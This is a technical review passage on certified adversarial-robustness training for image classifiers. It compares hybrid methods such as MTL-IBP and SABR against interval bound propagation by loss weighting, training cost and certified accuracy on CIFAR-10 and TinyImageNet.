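An α of 0.004 puts 99.6% of the weight on the attack loss and 0.4% on the IBP loss. Adversarial training uses only the attack loss, and a verifier can hardly certify the networks it produces, so it's surprising that such a small weight on the IBP loss makes networks so much easier to certify.

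Part of the reason is that the IBP loss can be very large, because the intervals widen with every layer in a network that hasn't been trained to keep them narrow. With α = 0.004, an IBP loss of 250 still adds 1 to the training loss. As training narrows the intervals, this contribution shrinks and the attack loss regains influence.

The gradients show the same effect even when the IBP loss is moderate. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the score difference is about 0.018 at d = −4 and 0.982 at D = 4. With α = 0.01, the weighted slope is 0.99 × 0.018, or about 0.018, for the attack term and 0.01 × 0.982, or about 0.010, for the bound term. The bound term therefore supplies over a third of the sum of the two slopes, even though its coefficient is only 1%. Its share is larger on images that the network already classifies correctly under attack, because they contribute little to the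 attack loss.

Exp-IBP needs a larger α because its gradient divides each loss's gradient by the size of that loss:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{Exp}=\mathcal{L}_{Exp}\left((1-\alpha)\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{adv}}{\mathcal{L}_{adv}}+\alpha\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{ver}}{\mathcal{L}_{ver}}\right)$$

A very large IBP loss therefore gets no extra influence from its size.

The other reason is the complete verifier that checks the network after training. On the CIFAR-10 networks for 2/255, IBP alone certifies none of the test images, but the complete verifier certifies more than 60%. At 8/255, branch and bound adds little to what IBP can prove, so training has to produce a network that IBP can nearly verify on its own, which requires a much larger α.

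A small α also limits how much training flattens the network. If we scale the output of the two-ReLU network by a weight a, the MTL-IBP loss is (1 + α)a. To get the loss below 1, a must be less than 0.996 at α = 0.004 and less than 0.667 at α = 0.5. With the IBP loss alone, a would have to be less than 0.5.

The α values for ImageNet64 may be too high. To limit the compute for verification, De Palma and colleagues ran the complete verifier only on networks trained with α of at least 0.05, and they suspect that lower values would give a better balance. The restriction also favours Exp-IBP, which has a lower loss at the same α.

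### Varying α

De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with a range of α values and checked the first 1,000 test images with several verifiers. As α rose, clean accuracy fell steadily. The share of images certified by IBP mostly rose, with exceptions for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Certified accuracy under the complete verifier sometimes rose and then fell, as Müller and colleagues found for SABR.

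At 8/255, the best balance was near α = 0.5 for all three losses. At 2/255, it was around 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP. Exp-IBP worked well only in a narrow range around 0.1. How a loss interpolates between the adversarial and IBP losses therefore affects how hard it is to tune, even if each has a good setting.

To test the effect of tuning α alone, Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of α from one millionth to 1, keeping every other setting as De Palma and colleagues had published it. Using CROWN as the verifier, they compared this with a search over all settings at once. At 8/255, the full search was only competitive with varying α alone. At 2/255, it did better in places by exploiting interactions between settings. This supports the idea that a single coefficient can cover most of the useful range, provided that the other settings have already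 been tuned.

The full search allowed α between 0.001 and 0.5, and some of the best settings are at the edges of this range. The published examples use α of 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 and up to 0.5 at 8/255, so values outside the range might do better.

Kaulen and colleagues also compared the three mixtures after tuning them equally, again without complete verification. At 2/255, MTL-IBP was slightly better where certified accuracy was high, CC-IBP was slightly better where clean accuracy was high, and Exp-IBP was a little behind. At 8/255, the three were close, with MTL-IBP ahead. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) likewise describes the expressive losses as roughly equal in certified robustness, but it relies on De Palma and colleagues' results.

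### Does a closer estimate give a better network?

SABR and TAPS are both designed to bring the training loss close to the true worst-case loss, but MTL-IBP is not. Its loss depends on α, and the best α need not be the one that estimates the worst-case loss most accurately.

De Palma and colleagues checked whether the two coincide by running the same experiment as for SABR on CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, with five values of α per radius. They again compared the α whose training loss came closest to the branch-and-bound figure with the α that gave the lowest sum of that figure and the clean loss:

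| ε | Loss | α | Reason for choosing α | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | closest estimate | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | lowest sum | 79.95% | 63.70% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | closest estimate | 79.86% | 62.43% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | lowest sum | 79.26% | 63.33% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | closest estimate | 51.45% | 35.29% |
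| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | lowest sum | 53.62% | 35.11% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.3 | both | 57.15% | 33.84% |

For CC-IBP at 8/255, the closest estimate lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised certified accuracy by only 0.18 points. That gain is within the noise, since repeated CC-IBP runs at this radius had a standard deviation of 0.29 points. At 2/255, the closest estimate gave higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy, and their total changed by well under one point. With one run per setting, these differences are too small to show that a closer estimate is harmful, but they do show that it doesn't reliably give a better network.

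The result is more certain at the smaller radius, where the networks with the lowest sum came from losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound figure. Because that figure is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, those losses must have overestimated the worst-case loss by even more. At 8/255, the better losses underestimated the branch-and-bound figure, so they may have been closer to the true worst-case loss than to that figure.

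This weakens the case for using more compute to get a closer estimate. MTL-IBP doesn't use the hidden attacks that account for most of TAPS's 83 passes per step at 2/255, and its networks are at least as accurate. But SABR's small box adds no passes, so there is no reason to expect that replacing it would save compute.

### Counting the passes

With k attack steps, an MTL-IBP training step takes k + 3 passes: k for the attack, one to compute the loss at the point it finds, and two for IBP on the full box. De Palma and colleagues' code computes the batch normalization statistics for training from the attacked images, so these need no separate pass. The statistics for testing also include the clean images, which takes an extra forward computation not counted here.

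This is the same count as for SABR. CC-IBP and Exp-IBP need the same computations as MTL-IBP and differ only in the last few operations on the scores and losses. (On TinyImageNet, the training times of the three were within 1% of each other.)

MTL-IBP saves compute mainly by using a one-step attack in most settings. A training step then takes four passes, only one more than IBP training. These are the counts for De Palma and colleagues' main networks, including one epoch of ordinary training in each run:

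| Dataset | ε | Attack steps | Attack radius | Passes per step | Epochs | Passes over the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8 | 4.2/255 | 11 | 160 | 1,750 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1 | 8/255 | 4 | 260 | 1,040 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 1 | 1/255 | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 1 | 1/255 | 4 | 80 | 320 |

The number of classes barely affects these counts, because MTL-IBP runs one attack per image. TAPS would need 999 hidden attacks per image on ImageNet64.

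Only the CIFAR-10 setting at 2/255 uses more than one attack step. It also uses a larger attack radius, though the IBP bounds still cover the original box. De Palma and colleagues enlarged the radius to give the attack loss more influence, much as ReLU shrinking does in SABR, and Mao and colleagues kept the larger radius in their benchmark. The larger radius adds no passes, because an attack step takes the same computation whatever distance it covers.

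With the larger radius, the loss may no longer be strictly expressive. A point outside the original box can have a higher loss than any point inside it, so the attack loss could exceed the IBP loss. This is probably rare when the IBP bound is loose, but 2/255 is also the CIFAR-10 radius at which hybrids gain most over interval-only training.

De Palma and colleagues also trained MTL-IBP with other attacks:

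| Attack | Passes per step | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean image) | 3 | 81.22% | 36.09% | 55.62% | 33.62% |
| One step | 4 | 79.70% | 62.67% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| Eight steps | 11 | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.30% | 35.19% |

At 2/255, the first attack step adds more than 26 points of certified accuracy, even though De Palma and colleagues raised α in the run without an attack to make that network easier to verify. The other seven steps add 0.6 points, but they nearly triple the pass count and multiply training time by about 1.6. At 8/255, the extra steps don't help, and leaving out the attack lowers certified accuracy by only 1.8 points and raises clean accuracy by 2.3. De Palma and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack is preferable on most benchmarks.

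Adversarial training with one-step attacks risks catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones. De Palma and colleagues used steps large enough to always end on the boundary of the box, and compared them with a smaller step size that earlier work had found to prevent the problem. Neither step size led to catastrophic overfitting. At 2/255, the large step gave MTL-IBP 62.67% certified accuracy and the smaller one 62.29%. They suspect that the IBP term prevents catastrophic overfitting by regularizing the network.

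Retuning can bring the extra attack steps back. In the examples that Kaulen and colleagues list, MTL-IBP uses seven to nine attack steps at a radius of 2/255, so a training step takes 10 to 12 passes. At 8/255 it uses either three or ten attack steps, for a total of 6 or 13 passes. Their search optimized only clean and certified accuracy, so it did not favor a shorter attack when a longer one did equally well.

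## How long do the methods take to train on the same hardware?

By pass count, a SABR or MTL-IBP training step with eight attack steps takes 3.7 times as much computation as an IBP step. The gap in training time is usually smaller. Hardware and code can affect training time more than the method does, as the rewrite of COLT's code showed, so a fair comparison has to run all the methods in the same code base on the same kind of machine.

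Kaulen and colleagues report the largest set of such timings, because they trained every method hundreds of times while searching for good settings. They ran IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP in the same software library, and on each benchmark all four used the same batch size and number of epochs.

### Search times for four methods

For each method and benchmark, they ran three searches of 100 training runs, with one Nvidia H100 GPU per search. The table gives the search hours for CNN7, with the ratio to IBP in brackets:

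| Benchmark | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 95.7 | 226.8 (2.4) | 236.7 (2.5) | 318.1 (3.3) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 158.8 | 296.9 (1.9) | 340.3 (2.1) | 457.4 (2.9) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 757.7 | 1,494.9 (2.0) | 1,576.5 (2.1) | 1,568.0 (2.1) |

The CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet searches used different versions of the H100 and different numbers of CPU cores, so their running times aren't directly comparable.

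SABR and MTL-IBP took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long to train as IBP. SABR was 4% to 13% faster than MTL-IBP on each benchmark. The two methods use the same number of passes for a given number of attack steps, so the difference may only reflect which settings happened to be tried in each search.

CROWN-IBP took about a third longer to train than MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at both radii, even though it runs no attack. Kaulen and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 without loss fusion because that generally gave better results. Each step therefore had to propagate a row of coefficients for every wrong class. Computing tighter bounds can thus take longer than computing loose bounds and running an attack.

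If the hours cover all 300 runs, the average CIFAR-10 run at 2/255 took 19 minutes with IBP, 45 with SABR, 47 with MTL-IBP and 64 with CROWN-IBP. The runs were fast partly because they used batches of 512 images, four times the usual size. Kaulen and colleagues chose this size to make full use of the GPU, although they had seen in preliminary experiments that large batches make certified training perform worse.

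### What the hours include

The search hours include some verification as well as training. After each run, Kaulen and colleagues tried to certify the test images with IBP, then used CROWN-IBP and finally CROWN only on images that the faster bounds had left undecided. This probably adds more time for the hybrids than for IBP. IBP bounds certify most of the provable images on an IBP-trained network but almost none on a typical MTL-IBP network for 2/255, so more of the MTL-IBP network's images need the slower verifiers.

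The number of epochs gives a rough check on how much this matters. Runs lasted 160 epochs at 2/255 and 260 at 8/255, so training alone should take 1.63 times as long at the larger radius. IBP's search took 1.66 times as long, close to that estimate, but CROWN-IBP's took only 1.44 times as long. If CROWN-IBP's training time per epoch was the same at both radii, about 37 of its 318 hours at 2/255 were spent on something other than training, and the extra verification is a likely explanation.

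SABR and MTL-IBP show the same pattern, with increases by factors of 1.31 and 1.44. Their searches may also have tried longer attacks at 2/255. Either way, verification probably inflates the ratios at 8/255 (1.9 and 2.1) less than those at 2/255 (2.4 and 2.5).

The TinyImageNet ratios may also be inflated. CROWN-IBP took 2.1 times as long as IBP on that dataset, but Xu and colleagues measured a ratio of about 1.5 for training alone with loss fusion. Verifying a network with 200 classes takes a lot of computation because CROWN may have to bound 199 margins for each image.

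The search also varied the number of attack steps for SABR and MTL-IBP, within a range of one to ten. This means 4 to 13 passes per training step, or 1.3 to 4.3 times as many as IBP. The measured ratios are averages over the settings the search tried, so they don't give the training time of any particular setting. The best MTL-IBP settings at 2/255 use seven to nine attack steps and probably take longer than the average run.

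### Wider and deeper networks

Kaulen and colleagues repeated the search at 2/255 on four other networks. CNN5 and CNN9 have five and nine layers, while the narrow and wide versions of CNN7 have half and twice as many filters in each convolution. These are the search hours:

| Network | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 63.0 | 111.0 | 113.7 | 135.2 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 75.5 | 172.7 | 182.2 | 211.4 |
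| CNN7 | 95.7 | 226.8 | 236.7 | 318.1 |
| Wide CNN7 | 164.3 | 399.8 | 409.5 | 624.3 |
| CNN9 | 140.7 | 336.1 | 340.0 | 435.0 |

The hybrids took 1.8 times as long to train as IBP on CNN5 and 2.3 to 2.5 times as long on the other networks. The ratio for CNN7 is therefore not unique to that network, though all five are plain convolutional networks of similar design.

The layer sizes imply that the wide CNN7 needs about 13 times as many multiplications as the narrow one, but its searches took only 2.2 to 3 times as long. Much of the time on an H100 must therefore go to work that depends little on the network's width, such as loading images and starting each GPU operation. Pass counts measure arithmetic, so they can't predict the absolute training time of a network this size on a GPU this fast.

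Pass counts are better at predicting how much time extra arithmetic adds. Going from the standard to the wide CNN7 almost quadruples the arithmetic and leaves the number of training steps unchanged. This added 69 hours to the search for IBP, 173 hours for each of the hybrids, SABR and MTL-IBP, and 306 hours for CROWN-IBP. The increase was 2.5 times IBP's for the hybrids and 4.5 times IBP's for CROWN-IBP. The pass counts predict 2.8 for a hybrid with an average of 5.5 attack steps, and 4 for CROWN-IBP. This is only a rough test, because each search selected its own settings and verification time also grows with width.

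### Why clock ratios are smaller than pass ratios

Most clock ratios for the hybrids are smaller than the pass counts suggest. One reason is that the counts include each attack step as a full pass, although an attack doesn't need the weight gradients. A full pass does three large multiplications per layer: one for the outputs, one for the gradient with respect to the layer's inputs, and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. If the code skips the last one, an attack step takes about two thirds of the computation of a full pass.

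With this correction, a SABR or MTL-IBP step with k attack steps takes 2k/3 + 3 passes, compared with 3 for an IBP step. For an average of 5.5 attack steps, the ratio to IBP falls from 2.8 to 2.2, near the middle of the range from the search times.

The table applies the correction to other timings. The first row is less reliable than the others because it compares timings from separate papers, 7.1 hours for SABR and 2.6 hours for IBP, although both papers used the same model of GPU. Each of the other rows compares runs within one study.

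| Comparison | Measured time ratio | Every attack step as one pass | Attack steps as two thirds of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABR with eight attack steps / IBP | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| TAPS with five ReLU layers in the attack part / with one | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| MTL-IBP with eight attack steps / with one | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Ten-step PGD / five-step PGD | almost 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| MTL-IBP with one attack step / five-step PGD | just under 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

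With the correction, the predicted ratios for SABR and TAPS nearly match the measured ones. For MTL-IBP, the measured ratio of 1.6 is still well below the prediction. The fixed work in each step, which here includes the warm-up penalties, brings the ratio closer to 1. Computing the bounds may also take longer than the two passes counted for it.

De Palma and colleagues say that the methods with hidden attacks add overhead to training, but Kaulen and colleagues did not include TAPS, STAPS or COLT in their search. Based on the corrected count, a whole TAPS run on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with five ReLU layers in the attack part and eight attack steps, should take about ten times as long as an IBP run and nearly four times as long as a SABR run.

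That figure is an estimate, and it depends heavily on where the network is split between the attack and bound propagation. With one ReLU layer in the attack part, the same calculation gives about twice the training time of IBP, which is less than for SABR with eight attack steps. On TinyImageNet, moving the split by one ReLU layer increased Mao and colleagues' training time from 3.5 to 10.9 days.

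### One attack step against several

The last two rows of the table come from *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, in which De Palma, Durand and colleagues studied whether certified training methods also help against attacks. They timed one epoch of each method ten times on one machine with a GTX 1080 Ti, using 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Their hybrids used N-FGSM, a one-step attack that adds random noise to the image before the gradient step.

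An epoch of MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP took slightly less time than an epoch of five-step PGD. Ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD. The order was similar on CNN7, CNN5 and PreActResNet18, a deeper, 18-layer network with skip connections.

A hybrid with a short attack can train in less time than ordinary adversarial training with a longer attack. When the short attack is N-FGSM, most of the hybrid's overhead comes from the bound, which adds two passes to the two that N-FGSM takes alone.

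MTL-IBP needs four passes and five-step PGD needs six, so MTL-IBP should have had a bigger lead. If an attack step takes two thirds of a pass, the figures become 3.7 and 4.3, which explains part of the discrepancy. The rest probably comes from the bound computation. Besides two multiplications per layer, it takes absolute values of the weights, converts between limits and centres, and normalises both. These operations involve little arithmetic, but reading and writing the large arrays still takes time.

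All these times are for single epochs after any warm-up. On the 160-epoch schedule common in certified training, the penalties introduced by Shi and colleagues slow IBP and Exp-IBP epochs until epoch 81, so their speed advantage over PGD is smaller over a full run.

### A cheaper substitute for the interval bound

To reduce the overhead with one-step attacks, De Palma, Durand and colleagues replace the IBP loss with a simpler penalty called ForwAbs (for "forward pass in absolute value"). It tracks only the width of each interval and ignores where the interval lies. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and **1** is a vector of ones, the widths are

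$$\bar\delta_1=2\epsilon\,|W_1|\,\mathbf{1},\qquad \bar\delta_k=|W_k|\,\bar\delta_{k-1}$$

and the training loss for a network with n layers is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}+\lambda\sum_i(\bar\delta_n)_i$$

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not SABR's box size. The formula leaves out the ReLUs, which can narrow an interval but never widen it, so the result is at least as large as the width IBP would compute.

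In the two-ReLU network on [−1, 1], the true output has a width of 1. ForwAbs gives a width of 4, because it adds the widths of x and −x, which are 2 each. IBP gives a width of 2, because each ReLU cuts its interval to [0, 1]. ForwAbs is therefore looser than IBP, but reducing the weights lowers both widths.

Computing the penalty takes one forward pass through a copy of the network without ReLUs, plus a backward pass for its gradient. The formula doesn't depend on the image, and batch normalisation uses the same statistics for the whole batch, so in principle the penalty needs to be computed only once per batch. In the timings, training with ForwAbs took only slightly longer than with N-FGSM alone.

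Because the penalty ignores the image, it is also the same for an image the network already handles safely as for one near a decision boundary. It grows very quickly with depth too, because the absolute weights of all the layers multiply. De Palma, Durand and colleagues had to use a λ of about 10⁻⁸ on CNN5 and as little as about 10⁻²⁴ on PreActResNet18.

They tuned ForwAbs for resistance to attacks. Their main measure was accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with the 160-epoch schedule, the averages over five runs were:

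| Training method | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified by IBP, 8/255 | Under attack, 24/255 | Certified by IBP, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9% | 0% | 14.4% | 0.5% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.3% | 0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1% | 0% | 15.1% | 0% |
| IBP | 29.4% | 29.0% | 16.7% | 16.6% |

At 24/255, N-FGSM suffers from catastrophic overfitting, which ForwAbs prevents. The resulting network takes less time to train than one trained with five-step PGD and resists attacks better, but its clean accuracy is much lower (30.2% against 49.3%). At 8/255, ForwAbs makes almost no difference to accuracy under attack.

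These networks can't replace the ones the hybrids produce. At 8/255, adding ForwAbs to N-FGSM cut the IBP loss to about a hundredth, but the loss was still around 20,000, and IBP couldn't certify a single image. A complete verifier might certify some, since it can do so for MTL-IBP networks on which IBP certifies none, but the comparison reports certified accuracy only with IBP.

A larger λ can make the bounds much tighter. In an early run on CNN5 with λ around 20, IBP certified a large share of the images, but accuracy under attack was low, so De Palma, Durand and colleagues chose a much smaller value for their main results. There is some reason for caution because the method of Boopathy and colleagues, which also propagates widths without a full interval bound, saved training time but had lower certified accuracy than IBP.

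## How much certified accuracy do the hybrid methods gain?

SABR and MTL-IBP take about two to two and a half times as long to train as IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, well-tuned hybrids reach a certified accuracy roughly eight to nine percentage points higher than IBP's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their certified accuracy is no higher than IBP's, and their clean accuracy is only a few points higher.

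### Three sets of results

The accuracy figures come from three kinds of experiment. In the original papers, each group mainly tuned its own method. For *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues retrained all the methods in one code base. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same number of training runs for tuning. Each entry below gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in percent:

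| Benchmark | Method | Original papers | 2025 benchmark | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | TAPS | 75.09 / 61.56 | 74.44 / 61.27 | – |
| | STAPS | 79.76 / 62.98 | 77.05 / 64.21 | – |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
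| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | TAPS | 49.76 / 35.10 | 49.96 / 35.25 | – |
| | STAPS | 52.82 / 34.65 | 51.49 / 35.11 | – |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
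| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | TAPS | 28.34 / 20.82 | 28.64 / 21.58 | – |
| | STAPS | 28.98 / 22.16 | 30.63 / 22.31 | – |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The last column shows the networks that Kaulen and colleagues chose to compare with the 2025 benchmark. Each network is one point in a range of trade-offs, and some methods reached a higher certified accuracy at other points in that range.

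The first column is the least reliable for comparing methods, because the papers used different verifiers. Shi and colleagues certified their IBP networks with IBP alone, while the hybrid papers used complete verifiers. On the 2025 benchmark's IBP network for 2/255, IBP certifies 54.22% of the test images and a complete verifier certifies 55.99%, so the verifier may account for about 1.8 of the 3.1 points between the first two columns. According to Mao and colleagues, the original papers also trained with three random seeds and reported only the best result.

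### How each source chose its settings

Kaulen and colleagues point out that most of the original papers don't explain how the methods were tuned. One exception is the MTL-IBP paper, whose tuning they describe as maximizing the sum of clean and certified accuracy.

Mao and colleagues searched a grid of hyperparameter values for each method, which took up to 250 training runs. They chose values for the highest certified accuracy and treated any improvement in clean accuracy as a bonus. They also corrected two errors in earlier code's batch normalization statistics. Some programs computed the statistics from only part of a batch when the whole batch was too large for memory. Others changed the statistics partway through a training step, so the attack and the loss were computed on slightly different networks. The 2025 benchmark computes the statistics once per batch.

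Mao and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of these corrections from that of tuning, but they give one example. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published IBP settings gave 93.10% certified accuracy in the original code and 93.18% in theirs. Tuning raised it to 93.80%, so tuning accounted for 0.62 points of the 0.70-point gain.

The search grid was narrow for the settings that matter most to the hybrids. For SABR's box size, it mostly kept the published value, and the only alternatives were larger. For MTL-IBP's α, it included three values per benchmark, the smallest of which was 0.01.

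### A search over both accuracies

Kaulen and colleagues argue that no single network can represent a method, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. For example, one of their MTL-IBP networks for 2/255 has 81.54% clean and 62.82% certified accuracy, while another has 79.10% and 64.61%. Neither is better on both measures. They therefore compare Pareto fronts, using the following search for each method and benchmark:

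1. Train ten networks with random settings. Measure their clean accuracy and estimate their certified accuracy with quick verifiers (IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN).
2. Fit two statistical models, one to predict clean accuracy from the settings and one to predict certified accuracy.
3. Pick the settings that should improve the Pareto front the most, train a network with them, and update both models. Continue until there are 100 networks.
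4. Repeat the search with two more random seeds and combine the three fronts.
5. Run a complete verifier on the networks that remain, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and build the final front from the results.

Step 3 measures a front by the area it covers. A network with 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy covers a rectangle of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and a second network adds the part of its rectangle that lies outside the first. An improvement anywhere along the front therefore increases the area. The search also sets minimum accuracies, such as 60% clean and 40% certified at 2/255, to avoid spending runs on networks with high clean accuracy but very low certified accuracy.

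For every method, the search covers the learning rate, optimizer, warm-up length, penalties and training radius. IBP and CROWN-IBP can also mix in the clean loss. For SABR and MTL-IBP, the search also covers the over-approximation coefficient, the number of attack steps, the step size and the attack radius. The search doesn't start from any published settings.

Its main weakness is the quick estimate in step 1. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the networks on each front by both quick and complete verification. The correlation between the two rankings was 1.0 for IBP at 8/255 but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The search may therefore have discarded MTL-IBP settings that a complete verifier would have ranked higher. If so, the measured gain at 2/255 is too small.

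### The gain for the added training time

Subtracting IBP's accuracy from MTL-IBP's gives similar results in all three sources:

| Benchmark | Measure | Original papers | 2025 benchmark | 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | +10.39 | +8.42 | +8.55 |
| | clean | +13.27 | +11.33 | +10.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | +0.47 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| | clean | +4.41 | +5.77 | +3.20 |
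| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified | +8.22 | +7.91 | +9.07 |
| | clean | +11.64 | +9.20 | +7.63 |

Better tuning cut the original gain in certified accuracy at 2/255 by about two points, but the gain on TinyImageNet grew slightly. The original gain at 8/255 was small and disappeared with better tuning.

The next table compares the 2026 gains with the search times. The last column shows the certified gain divided by the extra training time, measured in IBP runs. For example, a method that takes twice as long as IBP has an extra training time of one IBP run.

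| Benchmark | Certified gain | Time relative to IBP | Extra time per run | Points per extra IBP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +8.55 | 2.5 | 28 minutes | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.08 | 2.1 | 36 minutes | −0.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +9.07 | 2.1 | 2.7 hours | 8.4 |

These times are averages over the whole search, and the best settings take longer because they use more attack steps. The MTL-IBP network with 64.54% certified accuracy used nine steps. If each step takes two thirds of a pass, training this network takes about three times as long as IBP, and the gain falls to 4.3 points per extra IBP run. The same correction gives 5.8 points for the TinyImageNet network, which used seven steps.

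At 2/255, SABR gains more certified accuracy for its training time. One SABR network reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy with only four attack steps. By the same count, it takes about 1.9 times as long to train as IBP and gains 8.1 points of certified accuracy, or about nine points for each extra IBP run's worth of training time. Its certified accuracy is nearly the same as that of the best MTL-IBP networks, and its clean accuracy is higher.

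For TAPS and STAPS, the only comparable timings are those of Mao and colleagues. The table gives each method's certified gain over IBP in the 2025 benchmark, followed by its training time relative to IBP:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | +1.12 (2.3) | −2.69 (1.9) | +2.32 (3.0) |
| SABR | +7.62 (2.0) | +0.06 (3.7) | +1.14 (1.6) |
| TAPS | +5.28 (9.2) | −0.03 (3.0) | +1.76 (4.2) |
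| STAPS | +8.22 (3.8) | −0.17 (9.0) | +2.49 (4.9) |
| MTL-IBP | +8.42 (3.0) | +0.13 (2.0) | +7.91 (2.2) |

(The times are rough. SABR and MTL-IBP should take about equally long at 2/255, since both run eight-step attacks with three restarts, but MTL-IBP took one and a half times as long.)

TAPS took by far the longest to train at 2/255 and gained less than any other hybrid. STAPS matched MTL-IBP's gain there but took somewhat longer, and on TinyImageNet it took twice as long as MTL-IBP and gained less than a third as much. Nobody has tuned TAPS or STAPS as thoroughly as Kaulen and colleagues tuned the other methods, so their accuracy might still improve, but their training times would remain a disadvantage.

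The hybrids' gain at 2/255 is much smaller when compared with CROWN-IBP instead of IBP. Tuned CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified and 76.33% clean accuracy, which are 3.6 and 3.5 points below the hybrid MTL-IBP. CROWN-IBP also takes longer to train than MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet, tuned CROWN-IBP is only 0.6 points above IBP.

One could also use the extra compute for IBP, for example by training a wider network. De Palma and colleagues list results for a CNN7 of twice the width trained with IBP. Its certified accuracy was 56.18% at 2/255 and 19.92% on TinyImageNet, almost the same as that of the standard CNN7 in the 2025 benchmark.

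More tuning doesn't close IBP's gap at 2/255 either. The combined front from 30 MTL-IBP runs with random settings covered an area of 0.448, while IBP's covered 0.399 after all 300 runs. If every run took the average time, those 30 runs used about 24 GPU-hours and the 300 IBP runs used 96. The result was similar on TinyImageNet, with 0.103 for MTL-IBP after 30 runs and 0.070 for IBP after 300. At 8/255, IBP was ahead both after 30 runs (0.183 against 0.152) and after 300 (0.213 against 0.203). These areas seem to come from quick verification, which underestimates the hybrids more than it underestimates IBP.

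### What tuning alone changed

SABR on TinyImageNet improved the most between the 2025 benchmark and the 2026 search. Its certified accuracy rose from 20.96% to 27.42%, and its clean accuracy from 30.58% to 42.10%. Another SABR network on the same Pareto front has 28.86% certified and 40.61% clean accuracy. Retuning this one method therefore raised certified accuracy by 6.5 to 7.9 points, compared with the 9.1-point gap between MTL-IBP and IBP.

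Most of this probably comes from a smaller box, as in De Palma and colleagues' earlier retuning of SABR. Mao and colleagues kept the published λ of 0.4 because their rule only allowed larger values, while the networks that Kaulen and colleagues found use 0.001 or 0.002. The 2026 search allowed no value below 0.001, so an even smaller box might do better.

The search range also restricted SABR at 8/255, this time at its upper end. Kaulen and colleagues allowed λ only up to 0.5, although both earlier sources had used 0.7 at this radius. Their SABR network with the highest certified accuracy (34.96%) used λ = 0.5, the maximum allowed. The range, rather than the method, may therefore explain why SABR's certified accuracy is slightly lower in the 2026 results.

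CROWN-IBP gained 3.8 points of certified accuracy and 8.7 points of clean accuracy at 2/255. Its best network gave the clean loss well over half of the weight, whereas the 2025 benchmark had trained CROWN-IBP on the bound alone. Mixing in the clean loss limits how much training flattens the network, much as the attack loss does in MTL-IBP. Kaulen and colleagues also trained without loss fusion on CIFAR-10, so the mixture may not explain the whole gain.

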